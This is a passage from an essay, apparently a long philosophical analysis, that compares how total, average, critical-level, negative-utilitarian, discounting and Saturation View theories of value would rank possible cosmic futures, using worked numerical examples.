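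The two kinds of critical level also lead to different universes, because longer lives do nothing to reduce a per-moment subtraction. Someone with a critical level of 2 per day gets −739% from the total view's optimum however long its inhabitants live, while someone with a level of 1,000 per life may have almost no objection to it.

### What average and variable-value views want

An average utilitarian cares about average welfare, not population size. Blackorby and colleagues note that on this view, a population of any size in which everyone is equally well off is worse than a single person who is trivially better off. In the logarithmic model, if nobody else has ever existed, the best universe gives all the resources to one being. The comparison below assumes a million units and uses Ng's variable-value view with k at 0.9.

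| View | Number of beings | Welfare of each | Total view's retained share in this optimum | This view's retained share in the total optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 367,879 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Critical level of 0.5 | 223,130 | 1.5 | 91% | 82% |
| Variable-value | 35 | 10.3 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Average | 1 | 13.8 | 0.004% | 7% |

The losses between the total and average views are far larger than those between the total view and a low critical level. The share of possible value that a total utilitarian gets from the average view's optimum also shrinks towards zero as resources grow, because a billion times more resources would let a total utilitarian create a billion times more beings, while an average utilitarian would still want one. In the other model, where a mind's welfare can't exceed 10, an average utilitarian would be indifferent between one mind at that level and a trillion,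 so she would lose nothing in the total view's optimum, although a total utilitarian might lose nearly everything in the average view's optimum.

The variable-value view still implies the sadistic conclusion. Arrhenius starts with one person whose welfare is 100, again with k at 0.9. Adding two people with a welfare of 1 lowers the average to 34 and gives a value of about 92. Adding one person with a welfare of −1 gives about 94, so on this view it is better to add the person whose life is not worth living.

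### Why other populations matter

The average view normally covers everyone who ever lives, including the dead and any aliens. So adding one extremely happy being to a universe that has already contained 100 billion humans would barely raise average wellbeing. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) shows that including all these other lives completely changes the view's practical implications.

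Call the beings who will exist whatever we do the *background population*. Suppose it has Z members with average welfare z, and we add N beings with average welfare W. The new average is (NW + Zz)/(N + Z), so the improvement is

N × (W − z)/(N + Z)

If Z is much larger than N, the denominator is close to Z whatever we do, so the improvement is nearly proportional to N × (W − z). This is the critical-level formula with a critical level of z. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as the background population grows, the average view converges to this critical-level view, both in how it ranks options and in the relative sizes of the differences between them. Variable-value views do the same, and several views on which inequality is bad converge to versions of prioritarianism.

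Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the real background population includes at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals that have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming that 100 billion were alive at any time and a tenth of them died each year. Including all vertebrates over the last 500 million years raises the figure to 5 × 10²⁰. Weighting the mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons lowers it to about 10¹³, which is still a thousand times the present human population.

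They illustrate the effect by asking what sacrifice would be worth making to reduce the risk of human extinction. In their example, 10¹⁰ people are alive with a welfare of 1 each, and if humanity survives, 10¹⁷ future people will have a welfare of 2 each. The background population has an average welfare of zero, and the chance of extinction is 50%. With no background population, an average utilitarian would give up only 0.00000002 units of welfare per living person to reduce the risk by one in 100 million. With a background population of 10¹³, she would give up 0.00004 units per person, and with one of 10²⁰, about 0.2 units, a fifth of each living person's welfare. The last figure is almost exactly what the corresponding critical-level view implies.

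A background large enough for that choice may still be far too small for the choice of which universe to build. Tarsney and Thomas cite Bostrom's estimate that an interstellar civilisation could support 10⁵² lives of 100 years each. Suppose the total view's optimum in the logarithmic model contains 10⁵² beings, and the background is 10²⁰ animals with neutral lives. An average utilitarian would then want about 7 × 10²¹ beings with a welfare of about 70 each. That is far more than one being but a tiny fraction of 10⁵², and by her standards the total view's optimum would have only 1.4% of the value of her own.

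The views would converge here only if the background population were larger than the future population. This is possible if there are many alien civilisations. The whole universe is at least 150 times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if civilisations are spread evenly through it, more than 99% of them are beyond our influence. Tarsney and Thomas regard this as speculative and are much more confident about the animals.

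If the background is that large, how much an average utilitarian loses in the total view's optimum depends on the aliens' average welfare. If that average is zero, the average view agrees with the total view and loses nothing. If it is 2, the average view works like a view with a critical level of 2, and its retained share is −739%. According to Tarsney and Thomas, the average for small animals is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly below it, but advanced civilisations could have almost any average.

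A miserable background population would have a worse effect. If its average welfare is −2, the corresponding critical level is also −2, and the best universe in the logarithmic model is full of beings with a welfare of −1, whose lives are not worth living but raise the average. Blackorby and colleagues regard any view with negative critical levels as unacceptable for this kind of reason. Tarsney and Thomas add that when the background population is large, average views imply versions of the repugnant and sadistic conclusions, which people adopt these views partly to avoid. Depending on who else exists, adding a vast number of lives barely worth living can be better than adding a smaller number of excellent ones, and adding worthwhile lives can be worse than adding miserable ones.

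An average utilitarian could avoid all this by counting only beings whom our choices could still affect, such as those in our future. She would then again want very few beings with as much welfare as possible. But two people who accept this restricted view can produce an outcome that both consider worse than another they could have produced. Suppose Ann must create either someone with a neutral life, who will die before Ben makes his choice, or someone with a welfare of −1, who will live later. Ben will then create either three people with a welfare of 5 or one with a welfare of 6. If Ann creates the neutral life, Ben won't count it and will create the one person with 6, so the average by Ann's count will be 3. If she creates the bad life, Ben will count it and will create the three people with 5 to raise the average, which will be 3.5 by Ann's count. So Ann creates the bad life, although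 she and Ben would both have preferred the neutral life followed by the three people with 5.

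## Differences over suffering, repetition and time

Two utilitarians who agree about pleasure and population size might still disagree about three seemingly smaller matters: how much weight to give suffering, whether a second copy of an experience is worth as much as the first, and whether happiness counts for less if it comes later. Each disagreement changes only one number or rule in the value function.

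### How much suffering should count

Suppose a future contains H units of happiness and S units of suffering, and its value is H − kS, where k is the weight of suffering. The choice of k affects many decisions today. For example, a charity that can either prevent 10 units of suffering or create 30 units of happiness does more good by creating the happiness if k is below 3, and by preventing the suffering if k is above 3.

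But if designers can make happy minds that never suffer, without using more resources, the best universe contains no suffering. Its value is H − k × 0, or H. People who set k at 1 and people who set it at 1,000 would then build the same universe, and each would get 100% of the possible value.

Preventing suffering might also reduce happiness, though. Suppose one kind of mind yields 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering per unit of resources, while a painless kind yields 95 units of happiness. The painless kind is better if k is above 5. The table shows what happens if someone with a k of 1 makes the choice and fills the universe with the first kind.

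| Weight of suffering (k) | Best kind of mind | Retained share when someone with a k of 1 chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First kind | 100% |
| 10 | Painless | 95% |
| 100 | Painless | 0% |
| 1,000 | Painless | −947% |

The person with a k of 1 risks much less, because any of the others would choose painless minds, which have 96% of the best possible value by her standards.

A civilisation might also contain preventable suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that future decision-makers might let some persist out of respect for autonomy. Suppose one part in a million of a civilisation's experience is suffering, and all its experience is equally intense. If a unit of suffering counts k times as much as a unit of happiness, each million units of experience has a value of 999,999 − k. The civilisation is worse than an empty universe only if k is more than 999,999. At a k of 100, it loses about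 a hundredth of 1% of its value. If the suffering were a thousand times as intense as the happiness, the threshold would fall to about 1,000.

With a k of a million, happiness filling 20 billion galaxies could roughly make up for suffering filling 20,000. That k looks extreme for a headache, but some people believe that no amount of happiness could make up for suffering on this scale. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with Tarsney, discusses one such view, lexical-threshold negative utilitarianism. No single k can represent it, because beyond some point suffering outweighs any quantity of happiness. But happiness still has value on this view, so if painless minds are possible, the best universe is full of them.

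### When happiness has no value

According to *strict negative utilitarianism*, only suffering matters, so the value of a future is −S. Dividing the earlier formula, H − kS, by k gives H/k − S, which ranks futures in the same order and approaches −S as k grows. For any finite k, the best universe is full of painless happiness, but under strict negative utilitarianism that universe is no better than any other without suffering, including an empty one.

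Carlsmith uses classical and negative utilitarians as an example of people who are very alike and want opposite things. They think in similar styles and belong to the same blogging communities, but the classical utilitarians' ideal future is "Bliss" and the negative utilitarians' is "Nothingness". If we could be certain that bliss would involve no suffering, though, negative utilitarians would have no complaint about it, while classical utilitarians would still lose everything in an empty universe.

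In practice, nobody could be certain that an attempt to create a blissful universe would succeed. Suppose it had a one-in-a-million chance of creating an equal amount of suffering instead. The arithmetic is the same as for the civilisation with one part in a million of suffering, so anyone with a k below 999,999 would make the attempt. A strict negative utilitarian would refuse however small the risk, because she sees nothing to gain from creating happiness. Someone who ranks futures by suffering and uses happiness only to break ties would also refuse, although she would create the blissful universe if there were no risk.

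This helps explain why people disagree so sharply about settling space. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, from certain suffering-focused perspectives, settling other star systems might be a moral catastrophe no matter how people divided the resources.

### Whether a copy counts as much as the original

Yudkowsky imagines a mind without boredom that replays one experience for ever. A civilisation of digital minds could similarly run one blissful program on all its computers. The value of that outcome depends on how much the copies are worth.

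In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. If Unification is true, a trillion computers running the same blissful program contain no more pleasure than one.

Bostrom gives several arguments for Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain, so a hedonist would have no reason to object. The universe may also be infinite, in which case chance processes have probably produced every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were also true, nothing we did could cause any new pain or pleasure. Unification would also undermine science. In an infinite universe where the cosmic background radiation is 2.7 K, a few observers would still measure 3.1 K by chance. We can trust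 our reading of 2.7 K because that experience is far more common, but under Unification each distinct experience happens only once, so neither reading is more common.

Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical inputs. A surgeon swaps small parts between them until all the matter has changed places. You never seem to move across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there could be two matching streams of experience throughout, whatever we say about which person is which.

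Bostrom imagines a conscious program running on a computer made of copper wires. Someone then inserts a thin layer of insulation along the middle of every wire and component, so the two halves can no longer affect each other. There are now two computers running in step and, according to Bostrom, two experiences. A hedonist who accepts Duplication, as he does, could therefore double the pleasure in hedonium by adding insulation, while one who accepts Unification would see no gain.

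On Forethought's Saturation View, each additional experience of much the same kind adds less value, and the total for each kind approaches a limit. The draft illustrates this with a grid of nine kinds of experience, in three rows of three. An experience contributes to its own square and the squares next to it, and each square can be worth almost 1. If all experiences are of one kind, they reach at most six squares, so the universe is worth less than 6. A universe of varied experiences can be worth nearly 9, so in this example a universe of copies can achieve about two thirds of the possible value.

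In the full theory, the share is far smaller, because there are many more kinds and each experience affects only a tiny region. The next table compares three rules in a universe with room for a million experiences. The best experience, I, is worth 1 unit. Changing a trivial detail, such as a background colour, lowers its value to 0.999. There are also 999 very different kinds of experience, each worth 0.8 and available in many slightly different versions. Under the diminishing-returns rule, w units of welfare of one kind are worth 100w/(100 + w), so no kind can contribute more than 100.

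| Rule for copies | A million exact copies of I | A million slight variations on I | A thousand experiences of each of the 1,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every copy | 100% | 99.9% | 80% |
| Count duplicates once | 0.0001% | 100% | 80% |
| Diminishing returns | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |

Someone who counts every copy loses almost nothing in a universe of slightly varied bliss, and only a fifth of the value in the most varied universe. Someone who counts duplicates once loses nearly everything in the universe of exact copies, but trivial variations satisfy her. MacAskill, in a reply to readers also titled *The Saturation View*, points out that her ideal future is a huge number of almost identical lives. Someone who believes in diminishing returns gains nothing from trivial variations, and loses nearly everything in both the universe of exact copies and the universe of slightly varied bliss.

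A hedonist's loss of a fifth depends on how much pleasure the other kinds of experience yield from the same resources. If they yielded only a hundredth as much as the most pleasant kind, the most varied universe would be worth about 1% of the best universe by her standard.

These losses can arise even between theories that agree almost perfectly about populations the size of today's. Forethought suggests that it might take 10³⁶ copies to get halfway to the limit for one kind of life. Under a rule of the same shape as the one in the table, 10 billion identical people would then be worth only one part in 10²⁶ less than on the total view. But suppose a civilisation creates 10⁵² lives, the interstellar figure that Tarsney and Thomas cite. If all of them are copies of one life, together they are worth no more than 10³⁶ different lives. If they are spread evenly over 10²⁴ kinds, each kind has 10²⁸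 members, which is far below the halfway point, so the total is worth nearly 10⁵² different lives. The universe of copies therefore has about one part in 10¹⁶ of the value of the varied one, assuming the lives in both are equally happy.

### Is variety worth anything?

Sceptics of such a rule may say that variety appeals to us only because it helps people learn and explore, and because it is a sensible hedge when we don't know what is valuable. Forethought replies with a thought experiment in which a civilisation endlessly repeats the best possible moment and never creates a different one that is wonderful but slightly less good. MacAskill sees this as a tremendous loss. He also thinks most people would choose a long life of varied joys over one perfect moment on repeat, even if they could never get bored, and he asks why the same preference shouldn't apply across lives.

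Philosophers have also disputed the value of repetition within a life. Ben Bramble defends a form of hedonism on which purely repeated pleasures add nothing to a person's life. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) presents a dilemma for this view. Either the view treats pleasures and pains very differently and has implausible implications about how to maximise wellbeing, or it implies that a life of eternal pleasure can be no better for someone than a life of eternal suffering. A rule of diminishing returns is less extreme, since the second copy of a pleasure is worth almost as much as the first.

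The main argument against valuing variety starts with a world of varied people, in which the happiest has a welfare of 100 and the rest have slightly less. Raising everyone to 100 makes this world better, because some people gain and nobody loses. The improved world has the same number of people at 100 as a world of copies of the happiest person, so if only welfare levels matter, the two are equally good. The world of copies is therefore better than the original varied world. Elliott Thornley makes the objection in reverse, saying that moving from copies to variety makes some people worse off and benefits no one.

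MacAskill accepts this implication. Valuing variety means valuing a pattern in the world, as people do when they think that art or nature has value apart from its benefits to anyone. A hedonist who thinks that value depends only on how lives go for those who live them has no reason to be persuaded. But if MacAskill is right, even a universe of joyful and highly varied human-like lives could be a failure, because without alien or inhuman forms of life it might cover only a small part of the range of possible experiences.

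The rule also has to cover suffering. If suffering has diminishing returns, adding more to a universe that already contains a vast amount does almost no harm, and a single barely happy life could outweigh the added suffering. Forethought calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and regards the treatment of negative value as the strongest argument against the view. If only happiness has diminishing returns, a large enough amount of suffering outweighs any amount of happiness.

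An infinite universe poses a further problem for the Saturation View, because it may already contain endless copies of every experience. On the simplest form of the view, nothing we do would then add any value. Forethought prefers to solve this by counting each addition as infinitely small. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, by contrast recommends celebrating the possibility that the universe repeats forever.

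### A small discount rate

A *discount rate* gives value less weight for each year it is delayed. At a rate of 0.01% a year, happiness t years from now has a weight of 1/1.0001ᵗ.

| Years from now | Weight |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.000045 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Over a century, this rate reduces the value of happiness by only 1%, so it seldom affects anyone's choices today. But if a civilisation produced the same amount of happiness every year for ever, its whole future would be worth only about 10,000 years of undiscounted happiness.

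People who discount future happiness at different rates can still want the same universe. If a civilisation can't affect when its happiness occurs, people with discount rates of zero and 0.01% might support exactly the same plans. They disagree when resources would produce more happiness if used later than if used now.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, describe what could be the largest conflict of this kind. They suggest that advanced civilisations might lie dormant until the universe is colder, which could explain why we see no aliens. Waiting would save energy because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. A computer can avoid most erasure by running its calculations reversibly, but it must still erase bits to correct errors.

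The cosmic background radiation is now at about 3 K, and it cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years, it will reach a minimum of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a unit of energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. The mass-energy of the Earth could then power more computation than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe could today. They expect the practical gain to be smaller but still astronomical.

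The universe's minimum temperature matters to someone who doesn't discount the future. If the universe kept cooling forever, waiting another year would always be better, so there would be no best time to use the resources and she would never use them.

Suppose value is proportional to computation, and waiting 1.4 trillion years multiplies it by 10³⁰. That is equivalent to growth of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, so waiting is worthwhile only at a discount rate below that. A rate of 0.01% is about 2 million times too high. If someone with that rate used all the resources now, a person with a rate of zero would get about one part in 10³⁰ of the value she could have had. If she chose to wait instead, the person with the 0.01% rate would do even worse, because at that rate the weight of happiness in 1.4 trillion years is a decimal point followed by about 60 million zeros, and the gain from waiting removes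 only 30 of them.

The result is different if people discount for another reason. Someone might discount by the time a civilisation experiences instead of by calendar time. Sandberg and colleagues point out that digital minds could pause themselves and experience no wait, so this person would be as willing to wait as someone with no discount rate. Someone else might discount only because of the risk of destruction. A 0.01% chance of destruction each year gives almost the same weights as the table, but the risk applies equally to someone who values the distant future as much as the present, so both would want to use the resources early. Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilisations to have reduced such risks to a minimum.

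### Does waiting help?

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the case for waiting rests on a mistake in the physics. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the entropy has to go into the background radiation, which takes less energy when the radiation is colder. But today's universe is full of matter that is not yet as disordered as it could be, and a civilisation could put the entropy there.

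For example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasure of bits until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how much more disorder the objects can absorb, not on the temperature of space. A civilisation can do this now without giving up any computation later.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such difference within it. The only difference left is then between that matter and the cooling background. The number of erasures this allows depends on the square of the temperature drop, so a civilisation that exploited each small drop as it came would get almost nothing. Halving the steps doubles their number but cuts the yield of each to a quarter, so the total halves. The civilisation would therefore do better to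 wait for the lowest temperature. They caution that their model leaves out features of a real expanding universe, and that a more realistic model might remove even this late reason to wait.

If they are right, most of the conflict over timing disappears, because doing the computation early for an impatient person takes little from a patient one, as long as it doesn't waste the matter's capacity to absorb disorder.

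A conflict over distance remains. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, so at a discount rate of 0.01% a year, anything that happens there after a journey from Earth has a weight below 10⁻¹⁰⁸. An impatient civilisation would have almost no reason to send ships. Someone with a discount rate of zero would want all 20 billion reachable galaxies, and Bennett and colleagues' argument gives her an extra reason to take control of them early. She can't wait indefinitely, because the expansion of the universe will permanently separate clusters of galaxies in roughly 100 billion years.

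### What makes a difference harmless

How much people disagree about present-day choices can be a poor guide to how much they would disagree about the best possible future. Two people who give suffering a weight (k) of 1 and 100 would donate to different charities, but they might want the same universe. If their discount rates were instead zero and 0.01%, they would agree about nearly every charity, but each could see the other's ideal universe as almost worthless.

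The reason is that k multiplies only the suffering in a future, and the best universe may contain none. A discount rate or a rule about copies multiplies the happiness. This second multiplier is close to 1 for the populations and periods people deal with today, but it can be as small as 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻³⁰ in a universe planned by someone who ignores it.

Whether the loss is easy to avoid depends on what the person in charge would have to give up. In the examples, someone with a k of 1 loses only 4% of the value of her best outcome by choosing painless minds, and a hedonist loses 0.1% by allowing trivial variations, so a slight concern for the other view would be enough to make either concession worthwhile. The hedonist loses 20% by allowing real variety. Only an empty universe can satisfy a strict negative utilitarian who won't accept any risk of suffering, and a classical utilitarian who agreed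 to that would lose everything.

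## How value grows with resources and how rare the best uses are

Most of the futures that could actually happen are not the best possible future on any moral theory. People might settle many star systems and live well there without trying to maximise pleasure, satisfied preferences or anything else. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, on most plausible theories, a future like that would have very little of the value of the best possible one.

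The answer affects what people should work on. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that if it survives it will achieve 10% of the value of a best feasible future. Making survival certain would then add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every future in which humanity survives as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

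### Fussy and easygoing views

As before, extinction scores 0, a best feasible future scores 1, and a mostly great future scores at least 0.5. To test our intuitions about this scale, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a *common-sense utopia*. In this imagined future, a hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

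Common-sense utopia seems at least mostly great. If it scored below 0.5, we should prefer a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this sounds wrong, but they give two reasons to distrust the intuition. First, people can find it hard to notice terrible flaws in their own society. Most people since the invention of farming have lived with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and often even the victims didn't see them as wrong. Second, people tend to imagine that one more improvement would make their lives nearly perfect, then want more once they have it. We may misjudge our distance from an ideal world in the same way. Both points weaken the case for giving common-sense utopia a high score, but they don't establish what the score is.

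A moral view is *fussy* if few likely futures come close to the best by its standards, and *easygoing* if many do. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the futures that might follow if humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever that is. They call a view fussy if fewer than about 1% of those futures are mostly great by its standards.

How fussy a view is does not determine how well it does in another theory's optimum. The theorist who wanted a universe of music lovers and the one who wanted a universe of mathematicians are both fussy, since each wants every galaxy put to one use, yet each retains 99% of the possible value in the other's universe. Someone with an easygoing view, who would be content with one flourishing planet but sees no value in hedonium, gets nothing if a hedonist converts every planet to it.

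The definition also makes fussiness depend on what people are likely to do, because a best feasible future is only at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If the chance of anyone filling the universe with hedonium is below 1 in 10,000, a hedonist's best feasible future is something more ordinary, and hedonism looks less fussy than it would if hedonium had more supporters. The retained share avoids this problem because it compares futures with a theory's actual optimum.

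### Views without an upper limit

Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views by how the greatest achievable value grows with resources. On an unbounded view, this value can grow without limit. They set aside views on which value grows faster than resources, because such views imply that a high risk of extinction is worth taking for a chance to settle space slightly sooner.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also set aside unbounded views on which value grows more slowly than resources, calling them less plausible and fussier than bounded views. But a view can be fussier than a bounded view and still be fairly easygoing. Suppose the value of a future is ln(1 + s), where s is the number of stars put to the best use. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the reachable universe has about 10²² stars, or 500 billion for each of its 20 billion galaxies. Using all of them well would have a value of about 50.7,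 and using one galaxy well would have a value of about 26.9, so a civilisation that used the Milky Way well and never left it would achieve 53% of the maximum. If value is instead the square root of s, the same civilisation would achieve less than a thousandth of 1%.

The unbounded views Moorhouse and MacAskill take seriously are *linear*. On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, each large region of space and time adds its own value, whatever happens elsewhere. An ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. They conclude that, on such views, a mostly-great future must use almost all the available resources and put them to almost exactly the best use.

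That is slightly too strict for a threshold of 0.5. Putting half the resources to the best use would be enough, and so would putting all of them to a use half as good. The first condition might also be met without anyone aiming at the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think widespread settlement of other star systems is feasible and even likely, and people could have economic or political reasons for it. So the argument depends mainly on the second condition, and on how much worse an ordinary use of resources is than the best one.

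They argue that, on a linear view, some arrangement of matter must yield the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. According to Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, this mass copying now troubles MacAskill, and the Saturation View he has since developed isn't linear.

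Even a classical utilitarian might find that extra resources matter less and less in practice. For example, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that she might try to maximise the chance of producing infinite value, starting with the most promising methods. But they argue that her view would still be fussy, because she would want resources used for something very specific and unusual.

### Are the best uses far better than the rest?

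Moorhouse and MacAskill believe that value per unit of resources is probably *fat-tailed* (or heavy-tailed), meaning that a few uses are far better than nearly all the others. They point out that wealth, city sizes and citations to scientific papers all have fat tails, and that the best health programmes in poor countries do far more good per dollar than most others.

These comparisons are weak evidence about designed minds. Having money makes it easier to get more, and a much-cited paper attracts more citations, but there's no obvious reason why a similar process would make one kind of experience much more valuable than others. The health example is more relevant because it concerns good done per unit of cost. But it measures how well programmes produce a familiar good, while the dispute is partly about how much better one good can be than another.

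Intense experiences give more direct evidence. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. Dostoevsky said of the moments before his epileptic seizures that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of such bliss. Taken literally, this makes those seconds around a hundred million times as good as the same amount of ordinary life. Moorhouse and MacAskill think both men were probably exaggerating, but they suggest that if humans can have such experiences, very different minds might have far better ones.

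They also cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), who asked people to compare the two most intense experiences of their lives. More than half said the first was at least twice as intense as the second. Suppose intensities follow a power law, so that the chance of an experience above t is proportional to 1/t^α. The chance that the highest is at least twice the second highest is then 1/2^α, which is more than half only if α is below 1. A distribution with a tail that heavy has no finite average. But people who say "twice as intense" probably aren't measuring anything, so their answers aren't the excellent evidence for fat tails that measurements would be. An intense experience also need not be valuable in proportion to its intensity, and the survey didn't measure what resources a designer would need to produce one.

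Moorhouse and MacAskill add that being unsure whether the tail is fat is enough to give our expected distribution a fat tail. This can make the expected loss from settling for an ordinary good use large, even when a large loss is unlikely. Suppose an ordinary good use of a star is worth 1, and the best use has a 90% chance of being worth 1.1 and a 10% chance of being worth 100. On average the best use is worth about 11, so the ordinary use is worth only 9% of that. But there is a 90% chance that the ordinary use achieves 91% of what is possible.

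Good uses can be rare without fat tails. If a million possible uses had normally distributed values, like the candidate futures in the earlier example, only about 7,500 would be at least half as good as the best one. If the values followed a power law with an α of 1, on average only one other use would be that good. Fat tails make a bigger difference to how close the next-best uses come to the best. The second-best use would have about 96% of the best one's value in the normal case, and typically about half in the power-law case.

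### Moral power laws

A hedonist who wants to know what she would lose in someone else's optimum only needs to consider the things people would want to fill the universe with, because nobody picks a use of matter at random. Tyler John made a claim about those things in *Power Laws of Value*, an essay posted on the EA Forum on 17 March 2025 during its *Existential Choices Debate Week*.

John asks us to list all the states of the world that humans like for their own sake and want to promote, giving more room to those they want more strongly. His *Moral Power Laws* hypothesis is that moral value across this list follows a power law. If that is true, and people don't converge on the right values, he thinks the future might contain as little as 10⁻²⁰ of the achievable value.

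A power law alone doesn't imply a fraction as small as 10⁻²⁰. Suppose people want n different things equally strongly and divide resources equally between them, and the chance that a thing's value exceeds t is 1/t^α for any t above 1. For α above 1, the average value is α/(α − 1) and the highest is roughly n^(1/α). If people want a million things, the future achieves about 0.2% of the possible value when α is 2 and about 8% when α is 5. With an α of 2, people would have to want about 4 × 10⁴⁰ different things for the fraction to fall to 10⁻²⁰.

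John's figure is close to Bostrom's estimate, which he cites, that computers could eventually use matter about 10²⁰ times as efficiently as brains do. But, as with Shulman's claims about hedonium, this gives the hedonist an advantage only over people who insist on using brains. In later comments, John (posting as tylermjohn) says he expects about 75% of everything to end up as computers anyway, because they are so much more useful than animals. Maximising the amount of computing would then improve the world by only a third.

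John's other arguments concern what the computers run. The neurons in one human brain would be enough for 430 rats or an enormous number of nematode worms, and he thinks one of these options is probably vastly more valuable than the others. Computers will allow many more options. He doubts that science will discover exactly which computations are conscious, so he expects people to draw the line in different places and to disagree about how much each kind of computation matters.

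John points out that people who agree on how to measure pleasure could still convert it into moral value differently. One person might value minds with 1, 2 and 3 units of pleasure at 1, 2 and 3, while another values them at 1, 10 and 100. Suppose these minds require 1, 4 and 16 units of resources (invented figures). The first person would build only the smallest minds and the second only the largest. The first would consider the second's universe 19% as good as their own, and the second would consider the first's 16% as good. Both would lose most of the value, but they would keep far more than 10⁻²⁰ of it. To lose almost everything, people would need to use much steeper conversions or disagree about whether a mind is conscious at all.

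MacAskill asked John to imagine that MacAskill was about to fill the galaxy with whatever MacAskill thought best. He then asked whether John would really prefer a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of a future optimised by John. John replied that he liked MacAskill's values quite a bit but might still have to value his own judgement nonillions of times as much (a nonillion is 10³⁰), because MacAskill had admitted to caring little about scale. The exchange shows how large the stakes can be on a linear view, but it is poor evidence that small moral differences are ruinous, because the difference between caring about scale and hardly caring about it is large.

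One reader objected that John hadn't shown why value should follow a power law rather than some other distribution in which the best states are rare. The reader added that there is presumably a most valuable state, so the power law must stop somewhere. John had also argued that there is probably a sharp line where a tiny change determines whether a mind is conscious. The reader replied that such jumps don't imply that the best states are rare or far better than the rest. John agreed with all these points.

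The same reader said that a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value could still be amazing by every existing measure. Anders Sandberg, whom John quotes, thought that the essay treats missing the maximum as a disaster, when we could be glad that people will keep finding greater values. Moorhouse has said something similar about his own essay. A future that scores 0.00001 might be wildly better than the world today, and its joys and discoveries would be just as real, even though the score makes it sound barren.

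Another reader asked Moorhouse why anyone should aim at a narrow target that humanity will probably miss, rather than at a very good state that is easier to reach, especially if the best state lies in a different direction. Moorhouse answered that asking whether an action makes great futures more likely is a rule of thumb for increasing expected value. It doesn't oblige anyone to take whatever gamble gives the highest chance of a great future. He hopes that making great futures more likely and increasing expected value usually require similar actions, such as preventing a few people from seizing power.

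### Limits on the value of the whole universe

On a bounded view, value can't exceed some fixed limit. One reason to want a limit is that linear views seem fanatical. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

Moorhouse and MacAskill begin with views that limit how valuable the universe as a whole can be. If there are many alien civilisations, which they think very likely, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so they conclude that these views are linear in practice, and therefore fussy.

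Whether a stretch of the curve is short enough to be treated as straight depends on how quickly the curve bends. The argument works if value follows the curve W/(K + W), where W is the total welfare in the universe and K is a constant. On this curve, if aliens already have far more welfare than humanity could ever add, half of humanity's greatest possible contribution is worth almost exactly half as much as the whole.

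The argument fails on the curve 1 − e^(−W/K), which is also bounded above. If the rest of the universe has a welfare of T and humanity adds x, the value rises by

e^(−T/K) × (1 − e^(−x/K))

T appears only in the first factor, which is the same whatever humanity does, so it cancels when we compare one human future with another. If K equals the welfare in one common-sense utopia, that utopia is worth 63% of the most that humanity could achieve, however many aliens there are. The case analysis therefore leaves out a view about the whole universe on which a common-sense utopia is mostly great.

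The view has a serious drawback, though. On this curve, reducing total welfare by 10K is about 22,000 times as bad as humanity's greatest possible contribution is good, so a chance of more than about 1 in 22,000 of such a reduction would make extinction preferable. And if the rest of the universe already has infinite welfare, nothing humanity does can change the value on either curve.

### Limits on humanity's contribution

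Other bounded views limit the value of the difference that humanity makes, and ignore what happens elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views can prefer an option that gives the universe a worse prospect at every level. Suppose aliens have a welfare of either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and we can choose between two plans. The first adds 5 in either case, for a total of 5 or 15. The second adds 16 if the aliens have 0 and nothing if they have 10, for a total of 16 or 10. The second plan has a higher best outcome (16 against 15) and a higher worst outcome (10 against 5). But if the value of adding x is x/(1 + x), the first plan has an expected value of 0.83 and the second 0.47.

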